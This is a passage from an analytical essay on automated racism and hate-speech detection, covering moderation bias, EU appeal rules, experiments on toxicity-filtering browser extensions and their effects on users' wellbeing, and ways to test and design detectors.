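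People reported their own removals, and nobody could check every missing post. The researchers also had to decide which posts followed the rules, and many cases are debatable. Still, the pattern fits what tests of detectors have found about posts that describe racism. It also shows that counting removals per group can't establish bias, because two groups can lose posts equally often for very different reasons.

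Other minorities have similar complaints. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, cites leaked Meta documents. According to these, Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts they deleted were harmless, since deleting 77% of all harmless Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic posts from the platform. The figure is years old and isn't about racism, but Arabic speakers lost posts because a detector worked badly in their language, much as speakers of African American English do. The EFF also points to platforms that repeatedly misclassified LGBTQ+ content as sexually explicit.

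Someone who has lost a post about racism can reword the next one, write about something else, or leave. Self-censorship is the hardest of these to measure, because transparency reports don't include posts that people decided not to write. It can also spread to other users. In the experiment with the neighbourhood platform, seeing such posts suppressed put Black participants off the community, which is a plausible first step towards leaving.

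Some people keep posting but change the spelling of words they expect a filter to catch. This can keep a post from being removed, but it also makes the post harder to find by searching and confusing for newcomers and people who use screen readers. It may also make detectors worse. Suppose 1,000 posts contain a word for a minority group and 50 of them (5%) are hateful. If half of the 950 harmless posts used a coded spelling instead, only 475 harmless posts would still contain the plain word, and the hateful share would rise to about 9.5%. A model trained on these posts is more likely to treat the plain word as a sign of hate, so people who still use it will lose more posts.

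Leaving a platform is easiest for people who have another one to use. Someone whose customers, relatives or local campaign are all on Facebook will probably stay but say less.

### What an appeal can and can't do

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users three main remedies. A service that hosts content must give a user specific reasons when it removes or restricts their post, and must say whether it used automation to decide. Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and can't rely on automation alone to resolve these complaints. A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

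These duties fit platforms much better than extensions. A browser extension doesn't host the posts it hides, so its developer almost certainly doesn't have to give their writers an explanation under this law. If the extension reports a post and the platform removes it, the writer can complain about the platform's decision, but may never find out that a faulty extension prompted it.

An appeal is of little use if users can't explain their case. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals (Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made promises from Meta legally binding. Within four months, Meta must give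 users who challenge a removal a text box and the option to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

The text box in an appeal could matter a lot for the kinds of post that bias detectors get wrong, because the writer can explain that she was quoting a customer who insulted her, or that the slur is one her own community uses. A racist can give the same explanation, so whoever reads the appeal still has to decide whether it is true.

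Meta also has to make reporting easier, so users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026)). That should help people who see racist posts, but it will also bring more mistaken and malicious reports, so the better appeals will be needed. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and notes that wrongful account bans remain an unsolved problem.

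### Why reversals don't measure errors

Platforms and regulators often publish the share of appealed decisions that the platform reversed. People are tempted to treat this as an error rate, but it depends mainly on who appeals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and judges every appeal correctly:

| | Appeals from wrongly removed posts | Appeals from rightly removed posts | Reversal rate |
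|---|---|---|---|
| Few hopeless appeals | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Many hopeless appeals | 30 | 570 | 5% |

The true error rate is 10% in both cases. Spammers and trolls have good reason to file appeals they are bound to lose, which can lower the reversal rate even if the platform becomes no more accurate. Dividing the 30 reversals by all 1,000 removals gives 3%, which is too low because 70 of the people affected by mistaken removals never appealed.

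Those 70 aren't a random group, because people who write the platform's language well, know its rules and have time to spare are probably more likely to appeal. If Black users have learned to expect a refusal, they may appeal less often, and the figures will then make the detector look more accurate for them than it is.

Real platforms also judge some appeals wrongly. If the model that flagged a reclaimed slur, or a similar model, reviews the appeal, it will tend to repeat the mistake, and the low reversal rate will look like proof of accuracy. A platform can also raise its reversal rate by improving its appeals process. Once Meta adds the text box, more reversals could mean that people have been able to explain themselves.

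### Should a person decide every appeal?

In the second part of their series, York and McSherry make eight recommendations. The two that matter most to people who lose posts are that automation should help human moderators, not replace them, and that human moderators should decide appeals promptly and let users provide context. Companies should also disclose when they use automation and regularly audit it for bias, especially in languages with little training data. They should assess automation's effects on human rights and hold outside contractors to the same principles. The last two recommendations are for lawmakers, who shouldn't require automated moderation or dictate platforms' technical choices to favour or disfavour particular expression.

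One argument for automated moderation is the volume of reports. A former Meta moderator writes in Checkstep's *Who watches the automated watchmen* that the adult nudity team alone received over a million reported items a day. Checkstep sells moderation software, so it has an interest in arguing for automation. At 30 seconds an item, reviewing them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day without a break. Software is also faster, which matters because a racist threat that stays up for two days in a queue has already caused harm by the time someone reviews it.

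Automation also spares people from reading and watching terrible things for low pay. York and McSherry accept this as its main benefit but point out that the workers who label training data see much the same material.

Human review has its own weaknesses. Meta's systems once flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times, and two reviewers then reached opposite decisions about whether it broke the rules. A 2024 Verfassungsblog article argues that having a person review every complaint would be counterproductive. A tired reviewer with a few seconds per case may approve the software's decision by default. The article proposes that human reviewers instead look for patterns in the complaints and use them to improve the system for everyone.

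That seems right for spam, where most mistakes are alike and a fix to the system helps thousands of people. It's less convincing for a quoted slur or a story about racism, because these cases differ from one another and the writer may be the only person who can supply the deciding fact.

Removals of hateful content are also much rarer. In early 2025, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces in a quarter. At that rate, about 220 full-time reviewers could spend two minutes on each. Meta would need more people than that, because reviewers would have to know many languages and dialects and couldn't read hate all day without rest. But the company took in $201 billion in 2025, so it could afford to have a person check each removal before anyone had to appeal. The reviewers would still need good instructions for posts that quote slurs or describe racism.

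## What does hiding flagged posts do to the person who installed the tool?

Two randomised experiments have measured how extensions that hide toxic posts affect their users. In the first, participants spent a little less time on Facebook and wrote milder posts themselves. In the second, they became more anxious, depressed and lonely. Both extensions filtered toxicity in general, and the participants didn't know what the extensions did.

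### Less time on Facebook, and milder posts

For the first experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at desktop users in the United States. According to its store page, the extension could improve their experience of social media. Neither the page nor the ads mentioned toxicity.

For two weeks the extension only recorded what participants saw and did. Then, for six weeks, 391 of them used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube while it hid everything that scored above 0.3 for toxicity. The other 351 saw their feeds as usual. On Twitter, the extension typically hid a toxic post within half a second, often before the user had scrolled down to it, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap.

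The average toxicity of what the filtered group saw was 73% lower than in the control group. The platforms' algorithms didn't respond by offering this group more or fewer toxic posts. These were the main effects:

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | 1.3 minutes less (9%) | no clear change | 0.6 minutes less (7%) |
| Ads offered per day | 27% fewer | 6% fewer (weak evidence) | not measured |
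| Clicks to open a post's comments | 24% fewer | 13% fewer | not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | 30% lower | 25% lower | no clear change |

The filtered group also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. That is about as much time as they saved on Facebook and YouTube together.

The evidence that users' own posts became less toxic is stronger than the evidence that their engagement fell. An index of all the engagement measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations. This is a small change, and it is only marginally significant under a stricter analysis that accounts for similarities between the same person's days. The drop in the toxicity of users' posts on Facebook and Twitter remains significant under that analysis. Both effects came mostly from people whose feeds were more toxic than average at the start.

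Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious. Perhaps people who see fewer insults simply have fewer to answer. Toxicity doesn't seem to spread by changing people's standards, because both groups gave similar ratings to seven toxic comments at the end of the experiment.

For a bias detector, this would have a drawback as well as a benefit, because someone who never sees a racist comment can't object to it. Objections can themselves score high for toxicity, as Mihaljević and Steffen found with posts about antisemitism, so some of the drop in toxicity may have been a loss of counter-speech. The experiment measured only the scores, so it can't show whether users stopped insulting people or stopped arguing with racists.

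### A racist post and a rude one

Lower engagement doesn't show that the filter made people worse off, because people also click on things they dislike. To test this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 American adults. Everyone typed out two practice posts and then named the lowest payment they would accept for typing out 100 more.

The second practice post differed between groups. One group got a post declaring hatred of Black people, and another got the same sentence about Mondays. A third got an insult with a swear word, and a fourth got a polite version telling the reader they were "very misguided".

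The racist post made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments than the post about Mondays did, although they earned nothing by doing so. But they found the practice posts less entertaining in the racist version, rating them 24 out of 100 on average, compared with 35. They also wanted about $0.62 more for the job, on an average of $13.61, though this result is no longer significant without the 411 people from a pilot study. The swear word raised the entertainment rating from 34 to 39 and made no difference to the pay they wanted.

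People may be drawn to a racist post and still wish they hadn't read it. A toxicity filter hides such posts along with rude ones that some users enjoy. A filter that hid only racist posts could affect its users quite differently, but neither of the two extension experiments tested one.

### Hiding toxic posts made people more anxious and depressed

The first experiment also measured well-being and found no significant effect. But only 370 people answered the well-being questions, and well-being was not measured at the start. The results are compatible with anything from an improvement of about 0.17 standard deviations to a deterioration of about 0.24.

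The second experiment had mental health as its main subject. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, enrolled 1,394 American desktop users in two waves, one during the 2024 election campaign and one in the middle of 2025. The extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit, and used Perspective API for the scores. It assigned people at random to four groups:

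| Group | What the extension hid | Share of content hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Anything above 0.33 for toxicity | 7.6% |
| Toxicity and alienation | The same, plus anything above 0.7 for "alienation" | 9.0% |
| Random hiding | Posts and comments chosen at random | 6.0% |
| No hiding | Nothing | 0% |

"Alienation" is an experimental Perspective score for language that treats an opposing person or group as less human, inferior or out of place. Such language is closer to racism than toxicity is. But adding the score removed only about 1.5% more of the feed, and the two filters had similar effects. The researchers combined them in the main analysis, as they had planned before the experiment.

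The random group tests whether people felt worse because posts kept disappearing or because they lost toxic posts in particular. If random hiding didn't also make people feel worse, the loss of toxic posts would be the more likely cause.

Participants filled in two standard questionnaires at the start and again after six weeks. The GAD-7 measures anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21, and the PHQ-8 measures depression from 0 to 24. Both ask how often someone has had symptoms such as trouble relaxing or sleeping badly in the past two weeks. The basic calculation is

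effect = (change in the filtered groups) − (change in the control groups).

Subtracting the change in the control groups removes the effect of anything that affected everybody, such as an election. The full analysis also compares people only with others who started on the same date.

Symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). Anxiety rose by 0.7 points and depression by 0.9. At twelve weeks the overall effect was still about 0.13, but fewer people answered and the estimate is less precise. For comparison, an earlier trial of a meditation app found an improvement of 0.46 after four weeks.

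Hiding posts at random had no clear effect. The estimate was −0.08, which would be a slight improvement, with a standard error of the same size. The random group was an imperfect comparison because it lost somewhat less content than the filtered groups. But comparing the toxicity filters directly with random hiding gives an even larger deterioration, 0.20.

The most alarming result is that filtering raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression by 12 percentage points. About 31% were above one of the two screening cutoffs at the start. Scoring above a cutoff doesn't amount to a diagnosis.

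The 12-point increase is also less certain than the average effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues rescaled the depression scores to use the cutoff from a longer questionnaire, which in practice lowered the cutoff from 10 to 9. With a cutoff of 10, the increase is 9 points. They hadn't planned the cutoff analysis before the experiment, and its result is surprisingly large. About 29% of participants began with rescaled depression scores between 5 and 9, or roughly 6% at each score. If filtering had raised everyone's score by one point, about 6% of people should have crossed the cutoff, but the estimate is 10%. Either some people got much worse than others or chance inflated the figure.

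The average effect depends less on the choice of analysis. It is 0.14 instead of 0.15 in the analysis exactly as planned in advance, which includes everyone who answered the six-week survey. Leaving out the people with no recorded use of the extension lowers that to 0.12. Both the 0.14 and the 0.12 are statistically significant.

### Why fewer insults might make people lonelier

The most likely explanation is that people read toxic posts partly for company. A friend's rant about the local council is unpleasant, but the reader also learns what the friend is thinking about. Hiding enough of these posts makes the feed more polite, but the reader also sees less of what their friends think.

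Several results in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* support this. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, more than anything else the experiment measured. Mental health worsened by 0.17 for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics and often don't know each other.

The effect on symptoms was also larger for participants who saw a higher share of posts from peers, by 0.11 for each additional standard deviation. The extension couldn't see who was friends with whom, so the researchers inferred it. They counted a Facebook or X account as a peer if only one participant had seen its posts, it had never been verified, and its posts typically got no more than 20 likes.

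The effect also seems to vary with party affiliation. It was 0.19 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans, but 0.03 for independents. Hidden political posts that clearly favoured one party usually favoured the user's own. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts offered to partisans favoured their own side, 11% favoured the other, and the rest were unclear. The filter therefore often hid posts in which the user's political allies were rude about opponents.

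The evidence about loneliness is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The researchers added the loneliness questions after seeing the first wave's results, to help explain them. Only about 170 people, all in the second wave, answered the questions both at the start and after six weeks. In the first wave, which answered only at twelve weeks, the difference was just 0.07. Combining the two waves gives a difference of 0.21, which is still statistically significant. The researchers also left out one of the three questions in the standard loneliness scale by mistake.

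The results for peers and politics have a different weakness. The number of friends in each person's feed was not randomly assigned, and people with more friends in their feeds may differ in other ways, so the pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

The researchers described six discriminatory situations and asked participants how often each one happens. Filtering hardly changed the answers, even for situations that concerned the participant's own group. The results therefore don't support the hope that people who see less hostility might come to believe discrimination is rarer, which could make them feel better.

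### Would a bias detector have the same effect?

A good bias detector would hide much less. In the control groups, 7.75% of what people saw was toxic by the experiment's definition, and the filters cut this to almost nothing. The 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues found that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that removing ten percentage points of toxic content raises symptoms by 0.19 standard deviations. If the effect simply shrinks in proportion, a perfect filter for hate speech would raise them by

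0.19 × 0.29 / 10 ≈ 0.006,

which nobody would notice.

But the effect may not be proportional to the number of posts hidden, because people whose feeds contained more toxic posts didn't suffer more from the filter. Perhaps a few posts from certain people matter more than the total.

Hateful posts are so rare that a detector with a false positive rate of 1% hides more harmless posts than hateful ones. The result for random hiding is reassuring only about random mistakes, and bias detectors tend to wrongly flag people who are describing racism, using reclaimed slurs with friends, or arguing with racists. Some of those posts may come from people whose company a Black user values, so a filter she installed to avoid racists could leave her feeling more alone. Neither experiment tested this, but it follows from the explanation about loneliness.

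Neither paper reports how accurate the filters were on the posts that participants saw, though that would help to settle the question. In the second experiment, a language model classified about 9% of the toxic posts on Facebook as political, and between a quarter and a third of those on X. Nobody counted how many were racist, how many objected to racism, and how many were harmless.

Knowing about the filter could also matter. The second experiment offered people money to improve their social media experience and didn't explain how. Once it began, the filtered groups were no more likely than the others to report that their experience had changed. This helps the experiment, because people who don't know about a filter can't feel worse merely because they expect to. But in ordinary use, someone who installs a filter against racism knows why the feed is quieter and can switch it off. They may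 feel relieved and safer, which could cancel or outweigh the harm, but they might also wonder what the filter is hiding.

A filter that hides posts without notice can also endanger the user, who might miss a racist threat that includes their address.

Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 699 answered the six-week survey, and the main analysis covers the 664 of them who had also used the extension. People dropped out at almost the same rate with and without filtering, and giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out hardly changed the result. The comparison is therefore probably fair for the half who stayed, but those who left might have reacted differently. All participants were English-speaking Americans who used social media on a desktop computer, and the extension didn't affect what they saw on their phones. A filter that also covered phones would hide more posts, with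 unknown effects.

The effect on symptoms was similar for white participants and everyone else, but only about 220 people in the analysis weren't white, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The paper has no separate results for Black participants. Its "minority" category includes everyone who was female or not white. Loneliness rose by 0.24 standard deviations more in this category than among white men, though the difference is only marginally significant. This probably has more to do with sex than with race, since white participants and everyone else showed almost no difference in loneliness.

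### The people whom racist posts attack

Both experiments measured the effect on the average user, who isn't the target of most racist posts. Reading such posts is surely worse for people who are. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* cites a 2009 review by Pascoe and Richman that links the experience of discrimination to poorer health. That research is about discrimination in general. It is good reason to expect harm from racist posts, but it doesn't show how much of that harm a filter would prevent.

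In the survey experiment, respondents outside minority groups wanted $1.15 more to type out 100 posts after seeing the racist one, while respondents from minorities wanted almost nothing extra. The difference is only marginally significant, and the minority group included white people who weren't heterosexual. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues merely note this puzzling pattern. Someone who sees such posts every week may already have expected some among the 100 and set a price accordingly, so the result doesn't show that racist posts don't bother the people they attack.

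Other harms don't depend on whether the target reads the post. Research has linked hate speech online to violence against minorities. Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2025, cited in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*) studied a German law on moderation and found that reducing the supply of hateful content can reduce hate crimes. An extension doesn't reduce the supply, so if a Turkish shopkeeper in Berlin installs one to hide posts calling for attacks on shops like hers, the people who might carry out the attacks still see those posts.

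The first experiment does suggest a small indirect benefit, because people with filtered feeds wrote less toxic posts, which everyone else then saw. If many people used such filters, toxicity might fall even in unfiltered feeds. But the people most likely to install a filter against racism are presumably not the ones writing racist posts.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ask whether platforms should abandon moderation and answer "clearly no", because of offline violence, discrimination and the wider harms of hateful content. They also warn against subtracting their estimate of the cost to users, about $158 per person, from the benefits of preventing those harms, because they measured only the effects on readers. They object to hiding everything above a fixed score without giving users a choice. They suggest warnings that users can click through, thresholds that users set for themselves,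 and lighter moderation of posts from peers.

The last suggestion would suit a toxicity filter better than a bias detector. The user may well want to hear from a friend who swears about politics. If a friend posts something racist, the user may want to know that even more, but for a different reason. A racist classmate or colleague also counts as a peer, so someone bullied by people at school would get the least protection from them.

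### Reordering the feed

An extension can also reorder posts instead of hiding them. This might avoid some of the loneliness, since the user could still find a friend's angry post by scrolling far enough.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit. Its browser extension intercepts data between the platform's server and the browser, so it can add posts to a feed as well as rearrange it. Each algorithm was given to a seventh of the participants, and the remaining two sevenths formed the control group. The main result, according to the paper's full title, was less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". If so, improving a feed doesn't have to drive people away, although hiding toxic posts did to some extent in 2022.

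Piccardi and colleagues (2025, cited in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*) also reordered feeds, focusing on partisan hostility, and found that moving hostile posts changed how people felt about the opposing party.

Polarisation is a different outcome from anxiety or loneliness, and dislike of a political party is different from racism. Someone who feels warmer towards the other party may feel no differently about an ethnic minority. Reordering a feed also protects people less than hiding posts does, because a racist post far down the feed can still upset a user who reaches it, and heavy users will reach it more often.

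An extension works only while it stays installed. Of the 16,823 people who installed the one built by Stray and colleagues and completed the first survey, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it on 10 January, a little over three months after enrolment closed.

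## How can a detector be tested and designed to do less harm?

A developer can find many of a detector's errors before anyone installs it. That takes a few thousand harmless texts, people who know the communities that wrote them, and a trial in which the tool scores real messages without acting on them. Some errors will remain, so the developer also needs to design the tool to limit the harm they cause.

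### Harmless texts from the people concerned

The test texts should come from every community that will use the tool or whose posts it will check. In a private chat these are the same people. An extension that hides posts on X checks posts by millions of people who don't use it, so its developer has to choose which communities to include, and could sensibly start with the groups that existing detectors work worst for.

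A detector needs to be tested on two separate sets of messages for each group. One is a random sample of ordinary messages. The other contains hard cases, such as reclaimed slurs, accounts of racism, and posts that quote a racist remark in order to answer it. Mixing the two sets produces a meaningless average. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of a group's ordinary messages and 40% of its hard cases. If hard cases make up 5% of the harmless messages the group writes, the true false positive rate is about 3%. The measured rate would be 20.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, and 1% on a test set without hard cases.

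Members of each group should decide which texts are harmless, ideally after reading the surrounding conversation. They will sometimes disagree, as the annotators of the n-word posts did, so the developer can count errors separately on the texts that everyone called harmless, where a flag is clearly a mistake.

The test also needs hateful texts aimed at each group, because a tool that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero.

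### How many texts are enough?

If a detector wrongly flags about 5% of a group's harmless texts, estimating that rate to within one percentage point (with 95% confidence) takes

*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 texts.

Spotting a large gap between two groups takes fewer. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 10%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs

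*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430 texts.

Good detectors make fewer errors than that, and small rates are harder to measure:

| What the developer wants to know | Harmless texts per group |
|---|---|
| Whether two groups' rates differ, if they are really 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| A rate of about 5%, to within one percentage point | about 1,825 |
| Whether two groups' rates differ, if they are really 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
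| Whether a rate is below 0.1% | about 3,000, with no false positives at all |

All these numbers are correct only if the texts are independent, which they aren't if a few people supply most of them. If each writer contributes ten texts, and the results for texts by the same writer have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many texts, or about 820 instead of 430.

Someone who builds an extension in their spare time probably won't collect 2,000 texts from each of five groups, but even 100 hard cases per group are useful. If the tool flags 30 of the 100 cases from one group, the true rate is very likely between 20% and 40%, which is enough to show that something is wrong.

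### A trial in which the tool only scores

Test texts never quite match what people write in a particular chat, so the next step is to let the tool score live messages for a few weeks without hiding, labeling or reporting any of them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran their extension for two weeks without hiding anything, though they did it to get a baseline for their experiment.

The developer then reads a random sample of the messages that the tool would have flagged. A sample of 300 gives the precision to within six percentage points at worst, without a guess at the base rate. Because the tool has stored the scores, the developer can also compare thresholds on the same messages. Checking who wrote the false positives is also useful. If three regulars wrote half of them, those three people will often be wrongly flagged once the filter is active, even if the average user rarely is.

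A trial like this reduces privacy because somebody reads messages that would otherwise have stayed in the chat, so members should know about it beforehand. The trial also can't show how people will change their writing once the filter starts to act.

### Hiding posts silently

Silent hiding requires no action from the reader. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two randomised trials of it on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the first, the filter hid a comment only after a member reported it, when many people had already read it, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second, the filter scored posts with Perspective API as soon as people wrote them and hid those that scored at least 0.70, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%. In both trials, people visited,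 read and wrote about as much as before, and they wrote just as many offensive posts.

Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out the explanation that the filter was too weak. I̶t isn't that simple.

In the Nextdoor trial's control group, only about one post view in 1,700 was of an offensive post, so removing nearly all of them barely changed the feed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid 7% of what their participants would have seen, and found that filtering made people's own posts milder. The Nextdoor result should reassure a platform that fears losing visitors, but it is weak evidence about people whose feeds are full of abuse. Neither trial measured how many harmless posts the filter hid or how people felt.

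The first trial also tested a switch that undid the filter by bringing back all the comments under a post. Members used it less than 1% of the times it appeared. They may have been content with the filter or never noticed the switch. Either way, a developer can't count on readers to find the filter's mistakes through such a switch.

### Blurs, warnings and altered posts

People who get a lot of abuse tend to want to choose how a filter handles it. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech to imagine a new filter for Instagram. Over three rounds of surveys, the activists rated possible features for each part of the app, then divided a fixed number of points among them. The option to choose what happens to detected hate speech (removal, a blur, a warning or a folder for later) ranked first on four of the five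 main screens and second on the home feed, behind the ability to tell hate speech from counter-speech.

However, the researchers had suggested this feature at the start, while participants suggested most of the competing features in later rounds. The filter also didn't exist, so nobody had used it.

In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 23 disabled social media users mock-ups of filters for ableist comments. Most preferred a content warning to an AI rephrasing of the insult, which they found fake and patronising. But people can still open a comment hidden behind a warning. One participant expected to do so about 80% of the time out of curiosity, and a couple wanted to remove the button that reveals the comment. Others said they needed to know about death threats, so Heung and colleagues recommend that filters notify users of serious threats.

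Altering a post seems to work better when the post isn't abuse. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2025) describes DIY-MOD, an extension that changes only the part of a post that a user finds distressing. For someone recovering from an eating disorder, it can obscure the food in a photo of friends at dinner, and it marks the picture as altered. Participants in two user studies reported a greater sense of agency and safety. But that user wants to see the rest of the photo, whereas a racist insult usually contains nothing else the reader wants, and the reader may need the exact words to report it.

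None of these studies compares blurring with silent hiding on real racist posts. The case for blurring rests on what people say they want and how easily they can correct a mistake.

### Settings that people can understand

In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people while they tried controls on an imitation Twitter feed. The controls were an on/off switch for toxicity, a word filter, and two sliders, one for how toxic a comment had to be to be removed and one for how many toxic comments to remove.

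Participants understood the word filter easily, but many couldn't tell what "toxicity" covered, and some saw no difference between neighbouring levels of a slider. It helped to show examples of what each level would remove, but this also made people read the comments they were trying to avoid, so an extension should probably show the examples only when the user clicks. Similarly, one participant was uncomfortable typing the n-word into the word filter.

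Instead of a slider from mild to severe, most of the disabled participants preferred separate switches for types of abuse, such as accusations of faking a disability. A bias detector could offer separate switches for slurs, stereotypes and threats. Nobody in these studies used such a tool for racism. The developer would also have to test each category, because a model that recognises slurs may fail to recognise stereotypes.

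Letting users exempt chosen accounts looks like an easy improvement. Participants in both studies worried that filters would hide reclaimed words, and several of the disabled participants suggested exemptions for friends. Like Discord's exempt roles, these exemptions give the tool some information about the speaker.

The wording of a filter's settings also affects how people react to it. In 2021 Intel presented Bleep, a filter for voice chat in games, with sliders that let players set how much racism or misogyny they wanted to hear. Many people were appalled. Twitch had a similar control, but its users chose how much to filter out, and Jhaver and colleagues suspect that this wording is why it caused less anger.

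### Doubtful cases, reasons and undo buttons

HateBlocker leaves a comment visible when its model is unsure. This is a sensible default for a tool whose users can also scroll past comments, but it is a developer's choice that no user study has tested. A gentler version would use two thresholds, for example blurring posts that score above 0.9 and adding a small label to those between 0.7 and 0.9. The score-only trial can show how many posts would fall into each band.

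Some participants in Heung and colleagues' study trusted a warning more if it named the type of abuse, and thought they would be less tempted to open the comment. Others found the label itself upsetting. A reason can also mislead. Chance and Chang found that definitions of reclaimed slurs changed models' justifications more than their decisions, so a model may give a convincing reason for a wrong flag, and a reader who trusts it won't check. A detector could instead show the words that raised its score, which would be a cruder explanation but harder to fake.

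More than 90% of the activists wanted to be able to change the filter's decisions about comments. Some disabled participants asked for an undo button and a way to test what the filter removes. The Nextdoor switch suggests that an undo button should be on each hidden post, where the reader can see it, rather than at the top of the thread. These controls don't help the person whose post was hidden.

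### Who does the work?

Many people object to personal filters on principle, because the people under attack have to set them up and maintain them, while the abuser does nothing and everyone else still sees the abuse. One reaction to Bleep was to ask why users should have to do the filtering at all. Disabled participants made the same complaint about ableism. One said that platforms delete other kinds of hate speech, "so why is Ableism an exception".

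Configuring filters takes users real effort. A participant in Heung and colleagues' study kept adding new variations of the same insult to a word filter. An interviewee in Jhaver and colleagues' study used social media to relax on her lunch break and didn't want to spend it on unpaid configuration. Ready-made lists and good defaults reduce the effort, but someone still has to choose them.

Filters could weaken the pressure on platforms, because a user who never sees a racist post can't report it. But an extension's developer can't remove the post, and refusing to build the filter wouldn't make the platform act. Most of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed wanted platforms to remove the worst content for everyone and let users adjust what they see of the rest. That seems right, as long as platforms don't use filters as an excuse not to act. An extension could help by offering to prepare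 a report when a user opens a hidden post and finds that it is racist.

### BiasShield

*BiasShield* (Vieira and Sengul, 2026) describes an extension that uses a server to score content for misogyny. Users choose which detectors to run, and the extension can blur text and images until they click on them. A panel counts the misogynistic content found during the session.

On test data from Reddit, the text classifier had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.49. It tended to miss stereotypes and irony, such as a sarcastic remark about women drivers. At those rates, if a panel counted ten misogynistic posts, the user would have seen about 20. On an ordinary feed, where misogyny is rarer, precision would be lower, so the count could be too high or too low.

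The image classifier shows why developers should test each group separately. At first it wrongly flagged 34.5% of harmless pictures of women and 1% of other harmless pictures of people. After further training on neutral pictures, it flagged none in either group, while its recall for misogynistic memes fell from 0.913 to 0.875. The drop in false positives was worth the loss in recall, but Vieira and Sengul don't say how many pictures they tested, and zero errors in 100 pictures would still be compatible with a true error rate of 3%.

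The researchers tested BiasShield on a website they had built for the purpose and did not run a user study. They also give no false positive rate for posts in which women describe misogyny, which would be the hard cases for the text classifier.

### Mod-Guide

In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model the knowledge that its training lacked. Their tool advises people writing in Bengali on text that Hindus or Chakmas (an Indigenous people) might find insensitive. It covers hate speech and also milder text, such as remarks that dismiss a minority's beliefs.

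Eleven members of each community spent a month collecting 132 examples and explaining what was wrong with them. When someone enters a text, the program searches this collection for the most similar passages and passes them to GPT-4 along with the text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The passages change with each text, unlike a general definition of hate speech in the prompt, and the communities can add more without retraining the model. The user also picks a role for the model, such as teacher, mediator or judge.

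One post mocked people who wanted the army to leave the hills where many Chakmas live. GPT-4 on its own classified the post as neither hurtful nor insensitive. When given the community's explanations, it labelled the post dismissive and suggested more respectful wording, and an expert on Indigenous issues found this answer more accurate. Both versions failed to flag a vulgar sexual insult against Indigenous women in another post.

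The evaluation was very small. Two experts judged the answers to ten posts, and 15 people chose which role gave the most useful advice. Worse, the test texts came from the same collection that the program searched, so it could often look up an explanation of the text it was judging. A fair test would use texts from outside that collection.

Das and colleagues also did not report a test on harmless texts, which would be easy to find. For example, the Hindu expert pointed out that some schools of Hinduism reject idols, so a detector might tell a Hindu who writes about that tradition to respect Hindus. GPT-4 is also very old now, and a current model might need the examples less.

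### Helping the user to answer

The extension in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* produces no false positives because it doesn't flag anything. The user pastes in a hateful comment and has to add an idea for a reply. A language model then writes three drafts, which the user can edit and copy.

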